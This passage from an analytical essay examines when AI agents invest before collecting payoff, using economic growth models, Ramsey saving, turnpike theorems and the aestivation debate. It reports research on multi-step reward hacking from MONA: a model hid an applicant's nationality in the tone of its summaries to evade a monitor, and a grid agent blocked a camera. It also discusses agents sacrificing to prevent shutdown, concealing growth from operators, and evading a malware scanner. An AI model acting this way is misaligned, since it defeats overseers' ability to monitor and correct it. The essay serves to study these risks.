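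An agent can also have reason to invest without being a maximiser. Suppose the workshop program wants both paperclips and drawing pins, can make either on the same machine, and can't rank a gain in one against a loss in the other. Over 30 days it can make 3,000 items with one machine or 5,000 if it builds a second. Whatever mixture it could make with one machine, it could make more of both with two, so it prefers to build even though its preferences are incomplete. Incompleteness removes this reason only if the agent can't rank early results against late ones. For example, the program might be unable to rank 3,000 clips spread evenly over the month against 5,000 that all arrive after day 5.

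Developers may also discourage such gaps unintentionally. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people who supply preference data for training generally have to choose between two alternatives and can't call them incomparable.

### Training that looks only one step ahead

An agent with complete preferences will still not postpone payoff unless it gives weight to later results. In reinforcement learning, developers choose how far ahead rewards count during training. Ordinary training favours the action with the highest total of

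immediate reward + expected discounted future rewards.

Myopic training drops the second term, which is the same as setting γ to 0. If developers trained the workshop program this way on its daily clip count, it would not learn to build a second machine, because the days spent building it produce no clips. The program would also be of little use for any task that needs preparation.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way round this problem. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer judges how useful each action is likely to be later, and training favours the action with the highest total of

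immediate reward + overseer's approval.

Suppose the overseer understands the plan for a second machine and scores each day of construction at 150 and each day of ordinary production at 100. The program then learns to build the machine, although training never rewards it for the clips that the machine later makes. MONA therefore allows postponement, but only when an overseer can see in advance why it is worthwhile.

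MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines several steps to get a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control states or rewards after the current step, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. The MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets now, for instance by misleading the overseer.

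The researchers tested MONA in three artificial environments. In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that they were easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, which used the same rewards, the measured reward was lower but the code did better on the held-back tests.

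In the second environment, the same model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not. The MONA agent scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

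The third environment most closely resembles investment. An agent on a grid receives a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 at each step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, so the designers expect the agent to deliver one box. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The reward for the second box offsets the penalty for up to 100 extra steps, so a sufficiently far-sighted agent first spends time blocking the camera and then collects the reward twice. Farquhar and colleagues found that this behaviour became more likely as they lengthened the agent's horizon. The fully myopic agent with good approval delivered one box as intended. When they made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good performance without hacking.

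The approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, and the agent soon learned to pass nationality to that copy.

These experiments are good evidence that the training horizon affects which strategies an agent learns, at least in small environments that the researchers designed to reward cheating. They are weaker evidence that short training episodes produce an agent whose goals concern only the near future. Language models that learn to predict one word at a time can still write coherent paragraphs, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model might pursue longer schemes because of a "character" it acquired elsewhere in training. MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes a single step.

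### Why developers may want long horizons

A drawback of MONA is that an agent trained with it won't learn good strategies that no overseer would recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 by the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Experts first took the move for a blunder and later considered it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems and recommend more monitoring instead.

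Commercial pressure also favours longer horizons. Tarsney observes that systems able to carry out complex plans on their own could replace human labour, which might make them enormously valuable. Companies already promote long tasks. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* advises developers to have a coding agent keep a written plan and revise it as it works.

An agent can work for hours without caring about anything beyond the end of its task. A company that wants a week's work done has to train a system to give weight to results a week away, but in the workshop example that horizon is still too short to justify building a second machine. A system trained to run the workshop for a month would need to count results over the whole month, and so would have a reason to build the machine. The commercial argument therefore supports horizons about as long as the work customers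 want done, and gives less support to agents that plan for centuries.

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue that long-term planning agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that testing is unlikely to reveal this in sufficiently capable agents. They therefore propose that governments ban developers from building such agents, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory.

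*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) endorses the prohibition and describes these agents as far better than people at long-term planning. It also notes that training and use are hard to separate in an agent that keeps learning, which could make it hard for a regulator to determine how far ahead the agent has learned to plan.

The proposal and the objection both depend on the premise that only some AI systems have long planning horizons. If every capable system became a long-term planner, banning long-term planners would amount to banning capable AI.

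### Making exactly 100 paperclips

Designers could also give an agent a modest goal. Suppose the workshop program has to make exactly 100 paperclips, which takes its one machine a day. Like Bostrom's agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips, it can always use more resources to make sure of the count. Suppose also that it has no deadline, does not discount later success and faces no risk of interruption. If its chance of success is 99 per cent if it makes the clips today and 99.9 per cent if it first spends a year building better measuring equipment, it will build the equipment first.

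But if the program must have 100 clips by midnight, a year of preparation is worthless to it. After midnight, further checks can't change whether it succeeded, so it has no reason to continue them. Discounting can have a similar effect. At γ = 0.999 per day, success in a year is worth only about 69% as much as success today, so the program makes the clips now.

The deadline does not limit what the program does before midnight. If it could take over the neighbour's computers in ten minutes and use them to check the count, it would have a reason to do so. The goal must also end at the deadline. If the 100 clips have to stay in their box until next year, the program has to guard them until then, however quickly it makes them.

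A penalty on effort restrains the program from the start, and even a small penalty per check is enough to make it stop checking. But the penalty has to cover everything the program causes to happen. If it covers only the program's own processor time, the program has a reason to get another computer to do the work. Designers might instead ask for a 99 per cent chance of success and give no credit for more. All plans that reach 99 per cent would then be equally good, so the program would have no reason to choose or avoid an extravagant one.

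Deadlines restrain investment most when work arrives as separate tasks. Suppose the program gets a new order every morning, and its only goal is to finish that day's order by midnight. A machine that would be ready on Friday is useless for Monday's order, so the program doesn't build it on Monday, even if the program will still be running on Friday. It would have a reason to build the machine only if its goal also covered later orders.

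Another way to restrain a program is to limit the actions it can consider. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* uses this point to object to Omohundro's chess robot example. A chess program searches through chess moves, so more computing power may help it find a better move but can't lead it to a plan for breaking into other machines. The post accepts that a program with a wider range of actions might find such plans. For example, a military drone that can identify and kill combatants might well kill its opponent if someone taught it chess. An agent that can write and run code on a computer with internet access is closer to the drone than to the chess program.

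### Goals in ordinary words

Many current agents don't have a utility function that anyone wrote down. In what Tarsney calls a language agent, a person states an objective in ordinary language and a language model makes a plan. Other software carries out the plan and reports the results, which the model uses to revise the plan. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that such agents are easier to align reliably than agents trained by reinforcement learning, and therefore less risky.

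The objection relies on the unstated limits in ordinary requests. A shop owner who asks for 100 paperclips by Friday doesn't need to add that the assistant should stop at a reasonable count and leave the neighbour's property alone. A language model has learned from human writing what such requests usually mean. If the request supplies the agent's goal, that goal includes the usual limits on time and effort. Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o about curing cancer suggests that a model can recognise these limits.

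But a system that understands a limit may still break it, especially if further training rewards it for doing so. In the loan experiment, for example, the model's task was to decide without using nationality. Its summaries contained nothing the monitor would penalise, but reinforcement learning still taught it to use nationality in a way the monitor missed.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar danger in an imagined agent that learns to make money by using a computer. It discovers that it can do this by sending out ransomware, software that locks people's files until they pay. A scanner catches the malicious code. If developers then train the agent against the scanner, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner no longer recognises it. Hardly anyone who asked an assistant to make a profit would mean this, but the training rewards measured profit. The case for language agents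 is therefore strongest when the request itself determines what the agent pursues, and it weakens as developers train the agent more on measured results.

### Whether capable systems drift towards maximising

Short horizons and modest goals are useful safeguards only if the system keeps them as it becomes more capable. David Krueger's *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019) discusses the possibility that it won't. According to the convergent rationality thesis, as AI systems become more intelligent, they tend to become more like agents that choose actions by their consequences, even if their designers built them differently.

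Krueger gives the example of a system that learns to sort data into classes and is scored on its accuracy. It could get a perfect score by changing the test data so that every item belonged to the same class. In his experience, ordinary learning algorithms don't do this even when they can. If the thesis is right, such an algorithm would start to do it given enough capacity and enough pressure to improve its score.

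He suspects that the thesis is wrong in this strong form. Developers can make a system myopic or give it a flawed model of its environment, and he thinks there may be a level of rationality that a system can't reach by improving itself unless it started there. But he takes seriously the argument that training could produce a goal-seeking process inside a system that nobody designed as an agent, because running such a process may be the simplest way to solve a sufficiently complex task.

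Restrictions on a system can also fail unexpectedly. A comment on Krueger's post quotes OpenAI researchers who trained a simulated robot whose controller had no memory. They believed the robot sometimes stored information in the position of its arms.

Another commenter argued that capable agents would tend to correct their own defects. Suppose designers build an agent that is certain 51 is prime. If it builds a successor, it has no reason to make that belief unchangeable, because it expects any competent successor to reach the same conclusion. The successor can then discover that 51 is 3 × 17. A third commenter saw no general force pushing an agent's goals in any particular direction.

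Even if agents do correct themselves in this way, the process need not make them patient. An agent with γ = 0 gives no weight to later rewards, so it gains nothing from becoming an agent that does. An agent with a moving 30-day horizon has a reason to change, because tomorrow it will start to care about rewards on a day that it now ignores. But by its present standards, the best successor would count rewards until day 30 and ignore any after that, so the agent would replace its moving horizon with a fixed deadline.

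People are a more likely source of longer horizons. Several commenters expected developers to build goal-directed agents deliberately, because such agents are the most effective way to achieve goals in the world, or the only way developers understand. Krueger agreed that this incentive is a larger source of risk than any tendency of AI systems to become more rational by themselves.

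## When does it pay to invest before collecting?

An agent with a long planning horizon won't necessarily build capacity first. The workshop program builds its second machine only if more than ten days remain, and that threshold depends on what the machine costs and how much it adds. A more general model replaces these particulars with a rate of return, a deadline, a risk of loss and how much the agent values each additional unit of payoff. Any of these four can determine whether postponement is worthwhile.

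### Reinvest everything, then collect everything

Suppose an agent owns a stock K of something productive, such as machines or computers. The stock yields output at the rate rK, where r is the rate of return. At each moment the agent can either reinvest output to increase the stock or convert that output into payoff. The stock itself can't be converted into payoff. Payoff after a deadline T doesn't count. For now there is no risk and no discounting, and every unit of payoff is worth the same.

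When s years remain, the agent can collect a unit of output for a payoff of 1 or add it to the stock. A unit added to the stock yields r a year for s years, which comes to rs. Reinvesting is better when rs > 1, that is, when more than 1/r years remain. The same comparison applies to every unit, so the agent does best to reinvest all its output until 1/r years before the deadline and collect all of it after that.

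The stock grows exponentially while the agent reinvests, and reaches K = K₀e^(rT − 1) when the agent stops, where K₀ is the initial stock. The agent then collects rK a year for 1/r years, so its total payoff is K.

With a return of 10 per cent a year, a deadline of 50 years and an initial stock of 1, the agent invests until year 40. Its stock is then about 54.6, and it collects 5.46 a year for the last ten years, for a total of 54.6. An agent that never invests collects 0.1 a year, for a total of 5. If the deadline is ten years away or less, the best plan is never to invest.

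The same rule applies to much shorter tasks. An agent with eight hours to finish a job should build a tool first only if the tool returns, each hour, more than 12.5 per cent of the resources used to build it. A script that saves a lot of repetitive work easily meets that standard, but most ways of acquiring money or hardware probably don't.

In the model, the agent can always find another investment as good as the last. Suppose instead that the stock can't grow beyond 5 because the workshop has room for only two machines. The agent reaches the limit in year 16, collects 0.5 a year from then on, and ends with about 17. It is as patient as before, but it starts collecting 24 years earlier because it has nothing left to invest in.

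An agent postpones collecting for longer if the stock itself can become payoff. For example, an agent that wants money and invests money can reinvest until the last moment and then keep the whole stock, which is worth about 148 after 50 years.

### Discounting and the risk of loss

Now let h be the agent's discount rate plus its hazard rate. An agent with h = 5 per cent a year gives a payoff one year away about 95 per cent of the weight of a payoff today. A unit of stock with s years left is then worth

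r(1 − e^(−hs))/h.

The agent starts collecting when this value falls to 1, which happens −ln(1 − h/r)/h years before the deadline. At r = 10 per cent and h = 5 per cent, that is about 13.9 years. If h is at least as high as r, a unit of stock is worth at most r/h, which is no more than 1, so investing is never better than collecting, even with no deadline.

The following figures are for a return of 10 per cent, a deadline of 50 years and an initial stock of 1. The last column assumes that h consists entirely of hazard.

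| h per year | Years before the deadline when collecting starts | Present value if the agent invests first | Present value if it never invests | Chance of surviving until collecting starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 54.6 | 5.0 | 100% |
| 1% | 10.5 | 34.9 | 3.9 | 67% |
| 5% | 13.9 | 6.1 | 1.8 | 16% |
| 8% | 20.1 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 9% |
| 10% | 50 (never invests) | – | 1.0 | – |

As risk rises, the gain from investing falls well before the plan changes much. At h = 5 per cent, the gain is much smaller, but the agent still spends 36 of its 50 years investing.

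The last column shows that, with a hazard of 5 per cent, an agent following the best plan gets nothing about five times in six, because something stops it before it starts to collect. The plan is best only on average, because its rare successes are large. An expected-utility maximiser that values every unit of payoff equally accepts this gamble. Whether a real agent would accept it depends on how its goal values larger payoffs relative to smaller ones.

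### Goals with diminishing returns

Many goals have diminishing returns, so the first unit of payoff matters more than the hundredth. A common model sets the value of collecting at rate C equal to the logarithm of C, so each doubling of C adds the same value. An agent with this goal never stops collecting, because the logarithm falls without limit as C approaches zero.

With logarithmic value, no deadline, a 10 per cent return and h = 5 per cent, the agent always collects half its output and reinvests the other half. Its payoff starts at 0.05 a year and grows at 5 per cent a year. After about 14 years, it exceeds the 0.1 a year collected by an agent that never invests.

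The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) gives the general formula for an economy with a constant return and no deadline. In the present notation, the best share of output to reinvest is

(r − h)/(σr),

where σ measures how quickly additional payoff loses value. Logarithmic value corresponds to σ = 1. At σ = 2, the agent in the example reinvests only a quarter of its output.

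The formula is very sensitive to preferences. Assuming a return of 5 per cent, the entry applies it to figures that three economists used in studying climate change. William Nordhaus's discount rate of 3 per cent, with σ = 1, implies saving 40 per cent of output. Nicholas Stern's rate of 0.1 per cent, with the same σ, implies saving 98 per cent, which the entry calls outlandish. William Cline did not discount at all, but his σ of 1.5 implies saving 67 per cent, less than Stern's figures do.

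With a deadline, the agent again has a final period in which it only collects. Suppose it values payoff logarithmically and has 50 years, with no discounting or risk. It collects 20 per cent of its output at first, a third in year 20 and everything from year 40. Its total payoff is about 21.6, much less than the 54.6 of the agent that waits, but it receives something every year. Both agents have the same patience and opportunities, so the difference comes entirely from how they value payoff.

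### Ramsey on saving

The theory behind these results began with Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), he asked how much of its income a nation should save. He did not discount later enjoyment, a practice he considered ethically indefensible, and he avoided infinite totals by assuming that enjoyment has an upper limit, which he called bliss. The nation should then minimise the total amount by which its enjoyment falls short of bliss over time. Ramsey derived the rule that

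saving × marginal utility of money = bliss − present enjoyment.

Ramsey's example is a family with an income of £500 a year. If it spends £200, it enjoys 3 units of utility a year, which is 5 short of bliss at 8. Another pound of spending would add about 1/60 of a unit. Under the rule, the family should save the other £300, because 300 × 1/60 equals the shortfall of 5. He remarked that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

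Saving is useful only until a family reaches Bliss, the point at which it has enough capital to maintain the highest enjoyment possible. Similarly, an agent whose goal has a ceiling has no reason to keep investing once it can be sure it has reached that ceiling. If the goal has no ceiling and its returns diminish slowly, the agent has a much weaker reason to stop.

Ramsey also found that if the discount rate and the interest rate are constant, the share of income to save depends on their ratio, just as the agent with logarithmic value collects the share h/r. When the discount rate is higher than the interest rate, people run down their capital and borrow until they are close to subsistence. Someone with a long but finite life saves first and later starts what Ramsey calls "splashing", spending the capital down to whatever they want to leave their heirs.

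He assumed that no misfortune would wipe out the savings. He called wars and earthquakes the most serious factor his theory neglected, because they destroy capital as well as interest and can make the true rate of return negative. Ignoring such losses would also matter in a prediction about AI agents, since an operator who deletes an agent's files destroys its capital as well as the income from it.

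### The turnpike

After Ramsey, economists asked what path an economy should take between a given start and a desired end. They found that the best path over a long period usually spends most of its time near one state, wherever it starts and ends. Linear-quadratic versions of this result have precise conditions. According to *Ergodicity and turnpike properties of linear-quadratic mean field control problems* (2025), Ramsey first observed the pattern in 1928, John von Neumann developed it in 1945, and Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow named it after the American turnpike in 1958.

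*Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2025) quotes Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow's original comparison with a motorway surrounded by minor roads. On a short trip, the best route may avoid the motorway. On a long trip, it is best to drive to the motorway, stay on it for most of the distance and leave it near the destination, even though this adds some distance at each end. The motorway represents an economy growing as fast as it can. The mix of capital that grows fastest may not be the mix the planner finally wants, but it is the best one to have in the meantime.

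Two planners who want different final mixes of capital behave alike for most of a long period, which resembles instrumental convergence. An observer can tell their goals apart only near the end.

But a turnpike does not always involve postponement. Trélat and Zuazua prove their first theorem for a system that pays a cost at every moment, depending on how far its state and controls are from given targets. The best path stays close to a steady state x̄ except near the beginning and end. At time t, its distance from x̄ is at most a constant times

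e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T − t)),

where ν is a positive number that depends on the system but not on the length of the period. At ν = 0.2 a year and T = 50, this sum is about 1 at either end and 0.013 in year 25. Here x̄ is the steady state with the lowest running cost. The agent is therefore doing as well as it steadily can throughout the middle of the period, instead of giving up payoff until the end.

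An agent may spend the middle of a long plan growing or collecting its payoff, depending on whether it can keep growing and when its payoff counts. A planner that cares only about its final stock follows the fastest growth path, while one that cares about every year and has a best sustainable state moves to that state and stays there. Turnpike theorems therefore support the claim that different goals can lead to similar behaviour, but they don't show that this behaviour consists of accumulating resources.

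In the models, whether an agent should invest first depends on more than its patience. Omohundro and Bostrom's prediction is strongest for an agent with high returns, secure possession of what it builds and a goal for which more is always better. Bostrom acknowledged that steep discounting could make an investment worthless. In the model, discounting is too steep when its rate exceeds the return, so an agent that discounts at 5 per cent gains from an investment that returns 10 per cent but not from one that returns 4. Critics who expect AI systems to have short horizons also need to consider returns. If an agent can double its capacity in an hour, a one-day horizon leaves time for a lot of investment.

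### Paying for security

An agent can sometimes lower its hazard rate, and a patient agent will give up more to do so, because safety mainly protects later payoff, which matters less to an impatient agent. Suppose the hazard is 5 per cent a year in the 50-year model, and the agent can remove it permanently by giving up part of its initial stock. An agent that doesn't discount would give up as much as 89 per cent, because the remaining 11 per cent would grow safely to the same expected payoff as the full stock under the hazard. The most it would give up falls to 33 per cent if it discounts at 10 per cent a year, and to 20 per cent if it discounts at 20 per cent a year.

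Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves a related result without assuming a growing stock or a particular hazard rate. He describes each possible future as a list of utilities, one for each step, which ends if someone presses a shutdown button. An agent is minimally patient if, in at least one case, it would accept less utility at one step to get more later. Thornley shows that such an agent will in some cases give up utility early to either prevent or cause a later button press, and that more patient agents will give up more.

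His example agent tries to discover facts. To be useful, it should prefer discovering no facts now and 101 at the next step over discovering 50 now and none at the next. Suppose the agent also doesn't care whether a step with no discoveries comes before shutdown. It must then prefer discovering no facts now and 101 at the next step over discovering 50 now and shutting down. If it could use its first step to keep the button from being pressed, it would give up the 50 facts to do so.

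The proof assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, transitive, and independent of which other options are available. An agent with gaps in its preferences might therefore escape the result, though Thornley says someone would have to show how to train such an agent to be useful and accept shutdown. The theorem also concerns how much the agent would give up to interfere with the button, so the agent leaves the button alone if interfering is impossible or requires a greater sacrifice.

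Thornley finds training impatient agents promising, but he points out that impatience makes them less useful. An agent that won't give up 50 facts now for 101 later won't do much valuable research. He thinks the main question is whether people can ensure that interfering with the button requires a greater sacrifice than a usefully patient agent would accept. In the growth model, having to give up 40 per cent of the initial stock to interfere would deter the agent that discounts at 10 per cent a year but not the one that doesn't discount.

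People can also make the hazard depend on what the agent does. Suppose operators watch for unauthorised growth, so an agent with no discounting runs a 5 per cent annual risk of shutdown while it reinvests and none while it collects. Reinvesting then grows the stock by 10 per cent a year, but the risk reduces its expected value by 5 per cent a year. If a unit of stock is worth V, the net gain from reinvesting it is 0.05V a year, compared with 0.1 from collecting, so the agent reinvests only while V is above 2. It starts collecting 20 years before the deadline instead of ten. If the risk is 10 per cent or more, it never invests, however patient it is and however distant the deadline.

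This kind of oversight discourages the agent from postponing its payoff without making it impatient, so it can still do long tasks. But the oversight works only if operators notice the investment. An agent that could hide its growth would avoid the extra hazard, and a patient agent would have more reason to try to hide it.

### Rivals

Rivals can make investment less attractive by threatening what the agent builds. If thieves take 5 per cent of the stock every year, the agent's best plan is the same as if it had a 5 per cent annual chance of losing everything, as long as it values all payoff equally. If the agent knows that a rival will take the whole stock in year 20, its deadline is effectively 20 years instead of 50, so it stops investing in year 10. It ends with a payoff of about 2.7, compared with 2 if it had never invested.

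Competition can also make an agent invest faster. Suppose two agents with logarithmic value would each reinvest half their output if left alone, giving each a stock of about 1.65 after ten years. If the agent with more in year 10 can take the other's stock, one that reinvests nearly everything would reach about 2.7 and win, so both have reason to invest more than they would alone. An agent whose deadline is too close for growth to be worthwhile might still build up its stock purely for defence.

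Competition favours investing early if a large stock of resources deters rivals from attacking, but collecting quickly if the stock attracts attacks and is hard to defend. A long planning horizon doesn't determine which case applies.

Competition may also select for patience. Ramsey imagined families that live forever and differ only in how much they discount the future. In the long run, those with discount rates below the rate of interest reach bliss, and the others fall to subsistence. If AI agents could own what they earned, patient ones might similarly end up with most of the resources, even if developers built very few of them. But patient families prosper in Ramsey's model partly because nobody can steal or confiscate their savings.

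### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) describe an extreme case of postponement in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. As a possible answer to the Fermi question of why we see no signs of alien civilisations, they suggest that old civilisations may have gathered resources and then gone dormant. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through the hot season.

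The argument begins with Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. At temperature T, this is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Reversible operations avoid many erasures, but a computer still has to erase bits to correct errors. The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 kelvin and cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years, it will reach a minimum of roughly 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and the same energy would then allow about 10³⁰ times as many erasures. By this estimate, a civilisation that waited until then could do more computation with the mass-energy of the Earth alone than it could with that of the whole observable universe today.

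Sandberg and colleagues assume that nearly all goals benefit from more computation, so they expect civilisations with very different goals to have a reason to wait. They also assume that some civilisations arose long before humanity and can expand over large volumes, coordinate well internally and hold what they take. Their argument also requires that at least some of these civilisations choose to wait and are nearly invisible while they do.

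A civilisation should expand early because the expansion of the universe carries distant matter permanently out of reach. It should then wait to use what it has gathered, because the same energy supports more computation as the universe cools. Eventually the temperature stops falling, and further delay brings no comparable gain. Sandberg and colleagues say that this limit on waiting avoids the paradox of an "indefinitely postponed splurge".

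In the investment model, a gain of 10³⁰ over 1.4 trillion years is an average return of about 5 per cent per billion years. Waiting for the minimum temperature is therefore worthwhile only if the civilisation's discount rate and hazard rate add up to less than that, which would require patience and security far beyond human standards.

Sandberg and colleagues give reasons to think a civilisation could be patient enough to wait and also survive the wait. If it can pause itself, it would experience the wait as an instant, so it might not discount the delay at all. It might also have eliminated most threats to its survival and could keep adding backup copies. But accidents and invaders can still arrive while it is paused. With a hazard of only 1 per cent per billion years, it would have about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting until the end. An expected-utility maximiser that valued all computation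 equally would still wait, because a one-in-a-million chance of a 10³⁰-fold gain is worth a 10²⁴-fold gain in expectation. A civilisation whose goal had diminishing returns might prefer to use some of its resources first.

Because rivals are a hazard, Sandberg and colleagues expect a dormant civilisation to leave machines on guard. These might, for example, stop younger civilisations from launching self-copying probes. Two old civilisations that met would have roughly equal resources at the border and could fight, keep a boundary or merge. A defender could make conquest pointless by threatening to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. This might not deter an attacker that wanted to thwart the defender's goals, because the destruction would serve that aim.

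Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that a civilisation gains nothing by waiting while it still has unused resources. Erasing a bit moves disorder somewhere else, and the original argument depends on that disorder going into the background radiation. But the universe is now full of matter far from equilibrium, such as hot bodies near cold ones, which can also absorb disorder. Computation uses up negentropy, the amount by which a system's disorder falls short of its maximum. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error, whatever the temperature of space, so a civilisation loses nothing by using it now.

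Bennett and colleagues allow that waiting could pay later. Suppose a civilisation has used up all its negentropy except the difference in temperature between its own matter and the background. The number of bits it can erase is then proportional to

T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T),

where T_R is the temperature of its matter and T is that of the background. Let its matter be at 10 degrees while the background falls from 5 degrees to 1. If it uses the difference immediately, the expression is about 0.31, and continuing to use each tiny further difference as it appears adds almost nothing. If it waits until the background reaches 1 degree, the expression is about 6.7, or 22 times as much.

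Even then, the civilisation could enclose some background radiation in a container to absorb disorder, as long as it could still find matter to build with. Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting has no advantage until a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used it up. They caution that their model is simple and that the finite amount of background radiation may undermine both sides' conclusions.

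Their objection removes the reason to wait but gives a civilisation more reason to gather resources. If even lukewarm, inert matter can help it use the falling temperature, it has a motive to control as much of the universe as possible. It can also compute while it expands. Any negentropy it uses for computing is unavailable for expansion, so it still has to divide its resources between the two, but the colder future is no longer a reason to save them all.

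Both papers consider civilisations with extremely long horizons and goals that benefit from vast resources. They reach opposite conclusions about postponement because they disagree about how much a civilisation physically gains by waiting. The rebuttal has the stronger case on that point, since Sandberg and colleagues' multiplier depends on sending all disorder into the background, which a civilisation doesn't have to do while it is surrounded by usable matter.

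### What to measure in AI agents

The return on investment is easier to measure for AI agents than for civilisations. Experimenters could give some copies of an agent extra computing power, money or a better tool at the start of a task and compare their later progress with that of copies without it. They would also need to measure how much work an agent gives up to obtain these things itself. An agent that loses everything it built when a task ends has to recoup its investments within that task, whereas any files, accounts or tools it keeps can go on helping it over many tasks.

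The hazard rate partly reflects how often operators stop, replace or reset such agents, and how often agents lose their resources in other ways. The agent's choice depends on the risk it expects, so experimenters would have to vary the risk openly and observe whether the agent's behaviour changes. They should also check whether building capacity itself makes a shutdown more likely.

Experimenters could use the investment model to test whether an agent invests to maximise its total output or merely out of habit. Suppose an agent's stock returns 10 per cent per step, and its score is the total output it collects. A patient maximiser would never invest in a run of five steps, but would invest for roughly the first ten steps of a run of 20 and the first 40 of a run of 50. If the experimenters added a 5 per cent chance per step of losing everything, it would start collecting about 14 steps before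 the end. If that chance were 10 per cent, it would not invest at all. An agent that had merely picked up a habit of building first would respond much less to changes in run length and risk.

An agent might also fail to invest because it miscalculated. Asking it to work out the best plan before it acts would help show whether it is unable to find that plan or gives little weight to later results. Changing the scoring rule so that each additional unit counts for less would show whether the agent adjusts its behavior to how the goal is scored. Letting it sacrifice something to lower the risk would test the prediction that patient agents sacrifice more for security.

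These tests give the agent a goal and a deadline, so they can't measure how far ahead it plans without being told to. To measure that, experimenters could offer an investment that lowers the agent's score on the current task and brings returns only after the task ends. An agent that cares only about the task would refuse at any rate of return. If an agent accepted without being told to consider later tasks, that would be evidence of a longer planning horizon, and the lowest return it accepted would indicate how much weight it gives to what happens after the task.

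## Would a patient agent ever stop postponing?

Investing first serves a goal only if the agent eventually collects the payoff. In the investment model, a known deadline guarantees this, because the agent can work out from the start when to switch from investing to collecting. If there is no deadline, or the deadline keeps moving, the agent may never switch. It can also leave the collecting to a later version of itself, which may postpone it again or no longer have the same goal.

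### When later is always better

Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, describes an agent that receives nothing until it takes a particular action, and then receives a single reward. If it acts at step k, the reward is

(k − 1)/k,

which is 0 at step 1, 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. An agent that lives for m steps and counts early and late rewards equally does best to act at step m. The longer it lives, the later it acts. An agent with no last step never acts and so earns nothing, although it could have come as close to 1 as it liked. Hutter's summary is that "immortal agents are lazy".

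The agent's arithmetic is correct. Acting one step later always gives a higher payoff, so no plan is best. The agent could settle for 99 per cent of the limit and act at step 100, but step 101 would have been better by its own standards, and any other cut-off has the same problem.

A constant discount factor gives the agent a reason to stop. From step 2 onwards, waiting one more step multiplies the present value of the reward by

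γk²/(k² − 1),

which is more than 1 only while k is below 1/√(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 the agent acts at step 4 and gets 0.75. At γ = 0.999 it acts at step 32 and gets about 0.97. A hazard has the same effect as impatience, so an agent that doesn't mind waiting but runs a 10 per cent risk of destruction at every step would also act at step 4.

Discounting makes the agent stop waiting in this example because the gain from waiting shrinks. If the reward grew by 20 per cent at every step instead, an agent with γ = 0.9 would gain 8 per cent in present value from each step of delay, and it would wait forever. An agent in the investment model would also wait forever if it had no deadline, every unit of payoff were worth the same, and the return stayed above the discount and hazard rates combined. Lattimore and Hutter exclude such cases by assuming that no reward is greater than 1.

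Whether a patient agent ever stops postponing therefore depends partly on its surroundings. It will stop if it runs out of good investments, as in the workshop with room for only two machines, and a goal with diminishing returns can lead it to collect some payoff early. The agents at risk of postponing forever are those whose goals have no upper limit and whose investments keep growing faster than the agents discount future payoff.

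### A horizon that moves

Lattimore and Hutter's two-step agent counts only rewards from the present step and the next. It is offered nearly the same rewards as Hutter's immortal agent (1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on), and it also never collects. Unlike the immortal agent, which had no best plan to follow, the two-step agent has a best plan at every step but abandons it at the next.

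Looking further ahead doesn't stop the agent postponing if the horizon still moves. An agent that counted 30 steps would always plan to collect on the last of them, 29 steps away. The same thing happens in the investment model. With a return of 10 per cent and a fixed 50-year deadline, the agent starts collecting in year 40, but with a moving 50-year horizon it always expects to start in 40 years' time. If it valued payoff logarithmically, it would instead collect a fifth of its output every year.

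The two-step agent fails partly because it expects its later selves to carry out its plan. Lattimore and Hutter also consider an agent that knows its preferences will change and treats its later selves as other players in a game. A solution to this game is a set of choices that no player would want to change alone, given what the others do. The example has exactly two solutions. The agent is ready to collect at every odd step in one and at every even step in the other.

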